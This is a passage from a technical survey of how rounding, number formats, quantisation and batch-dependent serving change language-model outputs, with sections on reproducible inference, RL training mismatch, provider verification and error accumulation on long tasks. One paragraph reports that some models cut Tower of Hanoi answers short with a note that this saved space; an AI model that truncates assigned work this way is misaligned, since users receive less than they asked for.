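Using FP32 for more of the network can make agreement worse. When Du and colleagues also recomputed the final normalisation in FP32, TinyLlama's agreement fell from 63% to 44%. In their explanation, a partly upgraded pass produces logits that neither version would have computed, which can change tokens at steps where the two already agreed. The text then continues from a different token, with more chances to diverge.

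Running all the arithmetic in FP32 raised agreement to 88%, so FP32 in the body is not harmful in itself. The remaining 12% differed because the two versions had already rounded their weights to different 16-bit formats. When both versions also used the same FP32 weights, all the texts matched. The harm seems to come from mixing precisions within one pass, although the experiments do not isolate that cause.

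These results also count against the theoretical estimate that the output multiplication produces about 98% of TinyLlama's logit error. If the estimate were correct, doing this multiplication in FP32 at every step should bring agreement close to 88%, but agreement reached only 60%. Rounding in the earlier layers must therefore matter more than the estimate suggests.

The repair fails when those layers differ too much between the two versions. Du and colleagues tested this with FP8, an eight-bit format with only four significant bits. When they used FP8 in TinyLlama's output layer alone, a repair threshold of 0.25 raised agreement from 30% to 100%. The original threshold of 0.001 had almost no effect, because FP8 errors change tokens at larger margins. When they used FP8 in every linear layer, only 10% of texts agreed, and the repair added one percentage point at any threshold they tried.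 Evidently, a large enough error in the hidden state can change tokens whose margins are too wide for ordinary rounding to affect.

For the DeepSeek model, FP16 produced unstable intermediate values, including some that were not valid numbers, and most texts diverged within ten tokens. The repair also stopped helping TinyLlama when the software processed eight prompts together, which changes the order of its sums. For Qwen2.5-3B, the repair added 3 percentage points on one type of graphics processor and 20 on another.

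The two versions can agree without either matching a more precise calculation. The repair raised the share of TinyLlama's BF16 texts that matched those from a full FP32 run from 42% to 63%, but FP16 matched 90% without any repair.

### Changed texts and changed answers

Differences in the generated text matter more for some tasks than for others. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical programs in FP16 and BF16 for only 26.2% of the problems, but just four of the 164 test outcomes changed. In all four, the FP16 program passed and the BF16 program failed, but four cases are too few to show that FP16 is better for code.

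On GSM8K, by contrast, the same model's answer changed between right and wrong on 19% of problems. This may be partly because digits were overrepresented eightfold among the changed tokens. A changed digit in a calculation usually changes the result, whereas a program still works if a variable has a different name.

The results also depend on the model and the prompt. Qwen solved only about a quarter of the problems in this test, where it received a bare prompt instead of the chat format it was trained on. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% in its own chat format, and only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

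Longer solutions did not diverge more often. On 50 harder problems, TinyLlama wrote about 600 tokens per solution instead of 170, and 44% of the texts still agreed. If every token were equally likely to cause a divergence, the GSM8K rate would imply agreement in only about 4% of texts at that length. The risk must therefore be concentrated in particular texts or at particular points within them.

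### Plateaus around real hidden states

Number formats disturb the state only slightly. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, made much larger changes. They took the hidden states A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last token. They then ran the first prompt with its state replaced by

A + α(B − A),

where α goes from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

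One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", where the most likely next word is "quiet", and the same words with "in" in place of "very", where it is "a". For pairs like this, the final state hardly changed at first, jumped in the middle, and then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. The difference between the logits of the two predicted words changed in the same way. For prompts with similar meanings, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state moved at a steady rate, which suggests that both lie in the same region.

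The researchers then tested 1,000 random pairs of prompts from English books on models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training. In untrained models, the final state changed at a nearly constant rate, so the stable regions do not come from the architecture alone. These regions are also far larger than those in which a network computes a single linear function. Moving from one prompt's state to another's crossed about one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign.

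Threshold circuits, like the ones that restore bits in hand-built transformers, produce a flat region with a sharp edge. Trained models may therefore remove some internal errors in a similar way. The correction is not exact because the final state still moves slightly within a region, and when two tokens are tied, a slight movement is enough to change the output.

The evidence comes mainly from changing one token's state after the first layer. In one Qwen2 model, the jump was smoother when the change was made after the seventh layer instead. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

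### Compressed models with unchanged scores

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, often four instead of 16, to save memory. Developers usually check the result by comparing benchmark scores. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantisation schemes to Llama 2 and Yi models and also compared individual answers. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

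The flip rate and the change in accuracy can differ so much because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the score. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) expresses the flip rate as the sum of the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right rates, and the change in accuracy as their difference.

A multiple-choice question has more wrong options than right ones, so it is less obvious why the two rates should be similar. Dutta and colleagues explain the similarity by the margin, which they define as the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. With one four-bit scheme, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

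Suppose a model with these rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. It then loses 30 right answers and changes about 53 wrong ones. If half of the changed wrong answers become right, it gains about 26. The score falls by only 0.4 percentage points, although 56 questions have switched between right and wrong.

The same pattern appears in newer work on reward models, which score other models' answers during training or pick the best of several candidates. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantised reward models to four bits and counted how often this changed the models' preference between two answers. The table shows three of their results.

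| Reward model and four-bit scheme | Accuracy before and after | Preferences changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4-RTN | 87.54% and 82.58% | 12.33% | 258 | 110 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 88.41% and 88.38% | 3.99% | 60 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPTQ | 95.08% and 94.97% | 1.11% | 18 | 15 |

Shewale and colleagues describe these changes with the Gaussian model from the theory section, where σ is the typical change that quantisation causes in the difference between two scores. In this model, the chance of a changed preference falls from 50% when the scores are originally tied to 2% when they originally differ by 2σ.

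At least 89% of the changes occurred where the difference was less than twice σ. The model somewhat overestimated the total number of changes for every reward model that outputs a score, but it could be badly wrong for language models that name the better answer in words. For one of these, it predicted changes in 23.6% of cases, but the actual figure was 37.6% because preferences also changed at differences of three to five times σ.

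The Gaussian account also helps explain why larger models change fewer preferences. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's scores are further apart, relative to the noise, than those of the 0.6-billion-parameter model. Under one four-bit scheme, the larger model's scores differed by less than twice σ in 7.0% of comparisons, compared with 24.9% for the smaller model.

As with programs, many changes do not affect the final result. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, quantisation changed the chosen solution in 15% to 66% of problems, depending on the model and scheme, but changed the final answer in only 3% to 10%.

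### Does compression push in a special direction?

Quantisation noise need not be random, so it might affect close decisions especially strongly. Almeida Felicio tested this with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of the 19 models, including copies with random noise in their weights. She ran each copy on the same text as its original and compared their next-token predictions at every position.

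At positions with small margins, compression narrowed the margin about as often as it widened it. Most methods changed the margin about as much as random noise with the same overall effect on the predictions. That effect depends on an error's direction as well as its length, so the comparison does not imply that all hidden-state errors of equal length are equally harmful.

Measuring the effect on the output also makes it easy to predict how many tokens will change. The total variation between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Across the 802 copies, the share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, with no constant fitted to the data. If the average total variation is 4%, the top token changes at about 4% of positions. The rule was less reliable for code in two of the models she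 added later.

Compression can narrow even wide margins. *HiFA4* (2026) compares a model in BF16 with versions that compute attention in four bits. Even on questions that every version answered correctly, direct four-bit attention noticeably reduced the margins. This reduction does not affect the accuracy score, but it leaves less room for further error.

The same relation between margin and noise appears outside transformers, in systems that search for the stored vector nearest to a query. *When Does Low-Bit Quantization Preserve the Decisions of Vector Search?* (2026) tested 24 combinations of data and compression. The size of the compression error alone did not predict how many decisions changed, while the margins alone predicted it moderately well. The ratio of the two captured most of the association, but it was not a reliable guide on one dataset, where 28% to 64% of decisions changed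 at every ratio.

### Errors of equal length

Sparse autoencoders let us test directly whether the direction of an error matters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers treat these directions as candidates for the features a model computes with. The sum never matches the state exactly, so replacing the state with it introduces an error.

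An experiment in early 2024 replaced internal states in GPT-2 small with either an autoencoder's reconstructions or random vectors exactly as far from the originals. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions two to four and a half times as much as the random vectors, depending on the layer. This suggested that autoencoders lose something particularly important to the model's predictions.

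Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. The random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. When they drew random errors that matched this variation, the effect was much closer to that of the autoencoder's errors. The two effects were nearly the same at layer 6 but still differed at other layers. The autoencoder's errors therefore seem harmful largely because they lie in directions that the model uses, which most purely random errors miss.

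The errors are also partly systematic. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original state can predict about half of the error vector, and larger autoencoders mostly make large errors on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

The effect of a change can depend on its direction as well as its size. Removing an active feature from the hidden state moves the state as far as doubling the feature does, but in the opposite direction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) cites a finding by Jack Lindsey that removal harms the model's performance significantly more than doubling.

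Some long errors barely change a model's output. Lee and Heimersheim also tested autoencoders trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of the hidden state. These often reconstruct the state poorly but leave the predictions almost intact. When they moved the state further along the same error directions, the predictions changed little up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. Two real states at that layer are on average only 82 apart. By contrast, TinyLlama's rounding errors are about 1% of the state's length and can still change the chosen token when the top two are tied. Within this range, an error's direction and the margin between the top two tokens are better predictors of whether the output will change than the error's length.

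## Numerical variation in running systems

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, yet a language model on a shared server can give different answers to the same prompt, even with the same weights and number format. The number of requests that the server processes together varies, which affects the order in which the software adds numbers. Because of rounding, the sum depends on that order.

### How other people's requests change a sum

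A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch, because a graphics processor works most efficiently on many vectors at once. If the batch is large, each of the processor's cores can compute whole dot products for its own share of the outputs. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each dot product among several cores and then add their partial results. A sum of 4,000 terms might be computed as one running total in a large batch and as four totals of 1,000 terms each in a small one.

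Thinking Machines demonstrates the effect by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669. The example is extreme because its large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Their absolute values sum to about two billion, so the difference is less than a millionth of that.

Both calculations return the same bits each time they run. This counts against the common explanation that the variation arises because a processor's cores add their results as they finish, in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines points out that a language model normally uses no operation of this kind when it generates text. A server that received the same requests in the same batches would repeat its answers exactly. But users can't control what other people send, so the variation looks random to them.

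Attention can introduce further variation because a server may process a prompt in several pieces and store the keys and values of the earlier ones. Suppose the software sums over positions in blocks of 32 and handles stored and new positions separately. With 80 stored positions and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the stored positions and two for the new ones. Processing all 128 together would take only four blocks, so the partial sums would differ.

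### Eighty answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. With greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common appearing 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both versions are correct, since Queens is part of New York City.

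When Thinking Machines used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a graphics processor, and a batch-invariant kernel adds up each sum in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For attention, the kernel splits each sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so a sum over 1,000 positions always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however many cores are free.

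The fixed order makes the server slower. A test with 1,000 short answers from an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with the usual kernels and 55 seconds with the batch-invariant ones. An improvement to attention reduced the 55 seconds to 42. The matrix multiplications lost only about 20% of their speed. Thinking Machines attributes much of the remaining slowdown to attention software that nobody had yet optimised.

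### Reasoning models on different hardware

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how such variation affects benchmark scores in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They ran four models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, in 12 combinations of graphics processor type (two types), number of processors (two or four) and batch size (three sizes). Two were reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, and were allowed up to 32,768 tokens per problem. The other two were allowed up to 2,048.

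The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the reasoning models, varied most on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. With BF16 and greedy decoding, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings. The standard deviation in the length of its answers to each problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. The table shows its accuracy in the six settings that used Nvidia's A100 processor.

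| Processors and batch size | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 processors, batch of 8 | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 2 processors, batch of 16 | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| 2 processors, batch of 32 | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| 4 processors, batch of 8 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| 4 processors, batch of 16 | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| 4 processors, batch of 32 | 46.7% | 43.3% |

The model solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16 and always solved 13 in FP32. FP32 made the score repeatable but did not raise it, since the six BF16 scores average 45.6%.

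The same model's BF16 outputs differed between settings for 99.6% of the 500 problems in MATH500, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only 1.04 percentage points. As with compressed models, average accuracy varies much less than the text, because many changes don't affect the answer and the rest partly cancel out.

The spread in scores also depends on the number of problems in the benchmark. If a model solved each problem independently with a probability of 45% on AIME and 87% on MATH500, its score would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points on AIME's 30 problems and 1.5 points on MATH500's 500. The measured spreads are about this large, although the six A100 settings alone gave a smaller spread on AIME, 5.4 points. Changing the hardware or batch size can therefore move a reasoning model's score roughly as much as drawing new solutions at random.

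### Why long chains of thought are vulnerable

Rounding is more likely to change a token in a longer text because there are more steps at which the margin may be small enough. If the chance were one in 5,000 at every step, rounding would change at least one token in 4% of 200-token answers and 86% of 10,000-token answers. The real risk varies from step to step because tokens change mostly where the margin is tiny, as Du and colleagues found when they compared BF16 with FP16.

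In Yuan and colleagues' BF16 runs, the first difference between outputs usually came early. On MATH500, it came after an average of 65 tokens for the DeepSeek model and 104 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. But the DeepSeek model still had most of its text to generate, which left more room to try another method, make a mistake or correct one. The standard deviation of its answer length was about 2,800 tokens, compared with 53 for the Qwen model.

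When rounding errors are small, a text's length seems to have more influence on whether it diverges at all. On a set of hard programming problems in FP32, the DeepSeek model's texts diverged for 24% of the problems, after about 5,800 tokens on average. The Qwen model's texts, which were limited to 2,048 tokens, never diverged on this set.

FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16, so Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before the model uses it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of problems gave different texts, and the method needed 34% less memory than full FP32. All the multiplications still run in FP32, so LayerCast doesn't save arithmetic.

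LayerCast lets the order of addition vary but makes the resulting differences too small to matter at most steps, while batch-invariant kernels fix the order and leave the rounding errors as large as before.

### Separating the causes

Yuan and colleagues' comparisons show that the setting changes the answers, but they can't isolate which feature of the setting is responsible. A different type of processor may also lead the software to choose different kernels. Using four processors instead of two changes how the software divides the matrices and combines the partial sums.

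Yuan and colleagues looked at each factor separately by measuring how much the probability of the same token varied before the texts diverged. It varied slightly more on A100 processors than on the other type, and mostly less with larger batches. Using four processors instead of two generally increased the variation on the other type but often reduced it on the A100. Accuracy followed no clear pattern. The researchers suggest that small batches accumulate more rounding error, but they did not test this.

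The Feynman experiment gives clearer evidence about the cause, because Thinking Machines changed only the kernels and the variation disappeared. That result applies to one model on one server. People who use a commercial service can't see whether the provider has switched to another model or compressed the weights, as Yao and colleagues note, so two different answers from such a service are not by themselves evidence of rounding.

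### Serving the same bits every time

Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes based on batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode in the same month as the Thinking Machines post.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that this mode reduced SGLang's output per second by 24% to 36% on large sets of requests. The slowdown affects every request in the batch. In a test with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer, the speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

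The alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them. The check processes the new tokens again in groups of a fixed size, so it always adds numbers in the same order. If it produces a different token, the system keeps the check's token, discards everything after it and continues from there. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second.

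LLM-42 is fast because rounding rarely changes a token. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in varying batches, and the two outputs for a request often matched for hundreds of tokens. After the first difference, another usually followed almost immediately. Even when every request needed a reproducible answer, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11% of tokens. It also replaces the stored keys and values with those from the check, because the two sets can differ slightly even when the tokens match, and that difference could change a later token.

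Batch size is only one of the things that vary on a server. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same prompt always produces bit-identical logits, whatever else the server is doing. They tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode on two models, using the same attention software for both. The table shows how many pairs of logit vectors matched exactly.

| What varied | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
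|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 296 of 296 | 193 of 296 |
| Pieces into which the server split the prompt | 90 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Generating a text token by token, or processing it as a prompt | 384 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reusing stored keys and values | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

SGLang's deterministic mode also produced mismatches in every category on Gemma. A mode that works perfectly for one model can thus fail for another.

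Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a system that selects its kernels in advance and never changes them in response to load. They also wrote a computer-checked proof that the logits depend only on the preceding tokens, assuming that the compiler and a few other components work correctly. All 5,488 comparisons on seven models matched. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

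The proof covers only a fixed model on fixed hardware and software. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), batch-invariant kernels and LLM-42 don't make outputs match across different types of processor either. Qin and colleagues also state that their definition does not require the logits to be correct.

### When training and inference disagree

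Small numerical differences can do more lasting damage in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training software makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually generate the answers with one program, built for speed, and compute the weight updates with another. The two programs use the same weights but round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer.

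The differences can accumulate because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the programs differed by 0.1% at each token, always in the same direction, their probabilities for a 10,000-token answer would differ by a factor of about 22,000. If the direction were random at each token, the factor would typically be about 1.1.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, measured the mismatch between training and inference in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The mismatch grew with the length of the answer and was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The model's average benchmark scores did not reflect this difference. On AIME 2024, it scored 29.9% in BF16, 30.9% in FP16 and 28.4% in FP32.

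A test of how the mismatch affects training used 1,460 problems that the model could solve in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a sound training method should get close to 100%. In BF16, the standard method GRPO peaked at 73% with one software package and 84% with another, and then accuracy collapsed. The mismatch grew before each collapse, until the training and inference programs sometimes disagreed completely about a token, with one giving it a probability near 0 and the other near 1. Training in FP16 was stable and reached 99%.

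Switching to FP16 also makes the weight updates more precise, so this comparison alone can't show that the mismatch caused the collapse. Two other experiments provide stronger evidence. Qi and colleagues kept the training software in BF16 and changed only the number format of the program that generates the answers. Training remained stable for longer as that format became more precise. With FP32 it did not collapse, though generation took nearly three times as long.

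Thinking Machines made the two programs agree bit for bit. In its experiment, training collapsed when the mismatch was left uncorrected. Training ran smoothly with identical bits, and also with a standard correction that reweights each answer by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for it. Identical bits are therefore not always necessary, but Qi and colleagues found that several such corrections failed or slowed learning in BF16.

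### Checking a provider when the bits differ

A customer who pays for a particular model may want proof that the provider ran it. If the customer checks by running the model again and comparing the bits, an honest provider would fail whenever the two computers round differently. TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, accepts any result within set error limits for each operation. It is meant for models whose weights are public.

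The model's owner first publishes cryptographic fingerprints of the weights and the list of operations, along with error limits measured on several types of processor. The provider then runs the model and posts a fingerprint of the input and output. For a limited time, anyone can rerun the computation and challenge the result if it differs from theirs by more than the limits.

A challenge starts a search for the operation responsible. The provider splits the computation into parts, and the challenger picks the first part whose output falls outside the limits. They then repeat the process on that part. With ten parts per round, they can narrow 10,000 operations to one in four rounds. The system checks this operation against its worst-case rounding bound, or a committee reruns it and votes using the tighter measured limits. The worst-case bound is informative here because it covers only one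 operation, whose inputs both sides accept.

The system adds only about 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B when nobody challenges the result. Its protection depends on someone with suitable hardware repeating the computation, and on an honest majority in the committee. Yao and colleagues ran the models in FP32. BF16's unit roundoff is 65,536 times larger, so it would probably need much wider limits, which would leave more room for tampering.

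Error limits can't determine which token is right when the top two have nearly equal scores, because two processors may choose different tokens even when both run the model correctly.

An accepted result is evidence that the provider ran the agreed model on the agreed input, to within rounding error, but not that the answer is true. If the agreed model answers "13" to "7+5=", a provider who returns "13" passes the check, and one who corrects the answer to "12" can lose a challenge.

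## Error rates on long tasks

Wrong answers may also come from small errors in a model's learned weights. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, try to infer the size of such errors from a model's answers alone. They study long, repetitive tasks that need care rather than ingenuity, such as adding large numbers. In one example from their conference slides, a model adds 9627541239 and 2928938366 and answers 12556479065. The correct sum is 12556479605, so the model swapped two neighbouring digits.

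### How a small error becomes a wrong token

The argument starts from an ideal model, a hypothetical transformer that solves the task perfectly at every length. Such a transformer exists if precision and the number of intermediate tokens are unlimited. Raju and Netrapalli then describe the real language model, for a fixed prompt, by an effective model, a small transformer that would give the same answers, including the mistakes. Their main assumption is that the effective model has the same architecture as the ideal one but slightly different weights.

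At each step of the answer, the two small models compute slightly different final vectors. Raju and Netrapalli assume that the token is wrong exactly when the difference, the error vector, is longer than a threshold τ. They acknowledge that this is too simple, since an error's direction also matters. They partly account for direction by counting only the q directions in which an error could plausibly lead to another token.

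The error grows with the length of the task, c, because attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens. A model needs to attend to only a few tokens to add one column of digits, and a longer task has more irrelevant ones. If the query and key matrices are slightly wrong, each irrelevant token contributes a small error. Many of these errors point in the same direction, because the matrices are the same at every position and the tokens come from a small set, such as the ten digits. Their total therefore grows in proportion to c. If the errors were independent, like rounding errors with random signs, their total would grow only as √c.

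Growth in proportion to c can last only while the irrelevant tokens together receive a small share of the attention weight, because the weights sum to one. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a study of how language models count, points out that a similar assumption, that noise grows in proportion to the count, does not follow from the averaging in attention alone.

One wrong token makes the whole answer wrong, so whether the answer is correct depends on the longest error vector that occurs while the model writes. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this vector's component in each of the q directions follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σc. The randomness comes from the choice of problem, because the theory treats the error vector for any one problem as fixed.

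### The accuracy formula

The accuracy is the probability that the longest error vector stays below the threshold:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1)·e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. The formula has two parameters, the number of error directions q and the noise rate r = qσ²/τ². The product rc² is the average squared length of the longest error vector, divided by τ². A typical error therefore reaches the threshold at c = 1/√r.

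With q = 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table uses r = 0.0001, so a typical error reaches the threshold at c = 100. For comparison, the last column shows the accuracy if each token independently had a 0.46% chance of being wrong. At c = 100, this equals the accuracy for q = 2.

| Task length c | Threshold model, q = 2 | Threshold model, q = 10 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
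| 25 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 0.9% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | below 0.01% | 16% |

Independent errors reduce accuracy from the first token. In the threshold model, errors on short tasks are almost always too small to change a token, so accuracy stays close to 100% at first and then drops steeply as tasks get longer. The drop is steeper for larger q, because the length of a vector with many random components varies less between problems.

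On very long tasks, the comparison reverses, because accuracy falls as a power of c in the threshold model but exponentially with independent errors. With q = 2, both give about 1% at c = 1,000, but at c = 2,000 the threshold model gives 0.25% and independent errors give 0.01%. If the error grows as c^α, accuracy in the threshold model falls as c^(−αq), which the paper's appendix also gives. The main text has c^(−2αq), apparently by mistake. For α = 1 and q = 2, doubling the length would then divide accuracy by 16 instead of 4.

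### Eight tasks and three models

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which wrote a chain of thought before answering. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each combination of model, task and length. The table gives 1/√r, the length at which a typical error reaches the threshold, calculated from their fitted values of r, with q in brackets.

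| Task | Flash | DeepSeek-R1 | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list | 61 (4.2) | 66 (4.2) | 141 (1.8) |
| Repeatedly multiply by one number and add another | 102 (13.9) | 45 (2.8) | 132 (1.0) |
| Choose the non-adjacent list entries with the largest sum | 88 (11.1) | 51 (4.2) | 82 (13.6) |
| Write the first c moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle | 62 (3.2) | 34 (3.4) | 115 (3.0) |
| Add two decimal numbers | 16 (1.5) | 16 (2.3) | formula fails |
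| Add two decimal numbers by a prescribed method | 24 (3.5) | 32 (3.1) | 21 (0.6) |
| Add two binary numbers | 11 (9.5) | 15 (5.2) | 14 (8.1) |
| Multiply 7869 by a number with c digits | 7 (2.5) | 8 (5.5) | 11 (4.8) |

The curves fit well in nearly every case, with some deviations. For example, Flash was less accurate on short lists than predicted. According to Raju and Netrapalli, the formula for independent errors does not fit the data well.

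The paper interprets q as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one, but this interpretation is less secure. A binary digit has only one wrong alternative, yet the fitted values for binary addition range from 5.2 to 9.5, though other tokens could compete during the chain of thought. For repeated multiplication and addition, q ranges from 1.0 to 13.9 across the three models, although the possible answers at each step are the same.

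The data also don't determine how quickly the error grows. Growth as √c fits as well as growth in proportion to c, and the best average fit lies between them, at α = 0.74. Raju and Netrapalli chose α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which they find easier to interpret, so the case for α = 1 depends on their interpretation of q.

Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition was erratic and did not follow the formula. The theory requires one effective model with the same weights at every length, so Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. They tested this by prompting Pro, without using the word "addition", to split the numbers into lists of digits, pair the digits, add each pair and then handle the carries. Pro's accuracy then followed the curve. This supports their explanation, but nobody observed Pro switching methods, and the fitted q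 of 0.6 makes little sense as a number of directions.

### A prompt that reduces errors

If attention to irrelevant tokens causes the errors, labels that make the relevant tokens easier to find should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this on multiplication by telling Flash to treat each number as a polynomial. The number 7869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, and the model writes each coefficient on its own line with a label for its place. It then multiplies the polynomials, handles the carries and converts the result back into a number.

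With this prompt, the length at which Flash's typical error reaches the threshold rose from 7 digits to 16, compared with 11 for Pro with the ordinary prompt. According to the fitted curves, its accuracy with ten-digit numbers rose from 32% to 97%.

The improvement is large, but the comparison does not show that attention caused it. With the ordinary prompt, the model has to compute a few long products and their sum, while the polynomial prompt breaks the work into smaller steps. The polynomial prompt also includes a warning that the conversions are prone to error and an instruction to check them carefully. A prompt with the same steps and warnings but without the labels would be a better control.

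### Does reasoning collapse?

Raju and Netrapalli offer their theory as an alternative to two well-known explanations of why language models fail on long tasks. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Giving the models the solution algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have limited ability to follow logical steps.

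Accuracy that declines gradually as the number of moves increases can appear to collapse suddenly as disks are added, because a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With the threshold model's illustrative values, q = 2 and r = 0.0001, accuracy is 92% for six disks (63 moves), 46% for seven, 14% for eight and 4% for nine.

Raju and Netrapalli tested a variant of the puzzle with ten disks and varied only the number of moves they asked for. They shuffled the disks' labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution, and gave the models a simple rule for finding each move. Accuracy followed their formula, which they take as evidence that small errors accumulate and that reasoning does not fail. But Shojaee and colleagues had also supplied an algorithm, and they count the models' failure to carry it out as a limitation of reasoning. The two groups largely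 agree on what happens in this puzzle, but disagree about the cause and whether to call it a failure of reasoning.

Some other results are harder to explain by length. Models failed the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. River Crossing requires a search for valid moves, so the threshold model does not cover it. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. A curve based only on the number of moves does not predict this difference.

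*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the language model Claude Opus, blames the design of the experiments for the models' failures. Long solutions could exceed the output limit, and some models ended their answers early with a note that this was to save space. The River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

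In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and those with more than 12 disks. They reply that output limits can't explain the remaining failures, because the first mistake with eight disks came around move 40 of 255. Lawsen himself estimates that 12 or 13 disks would fit within the limit. His program test is good evidence that the models know the algorithm, but it does not measure whether they can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

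### Can transformers combine steps?

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the other explanation, that transformers match patterns from their training data instead of learning to combine steps systematically. GPT-4 got only 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right. GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it was trained on worked solutions. The paper also gives a theoretical argument that errors accumulate exponentially over many steps.

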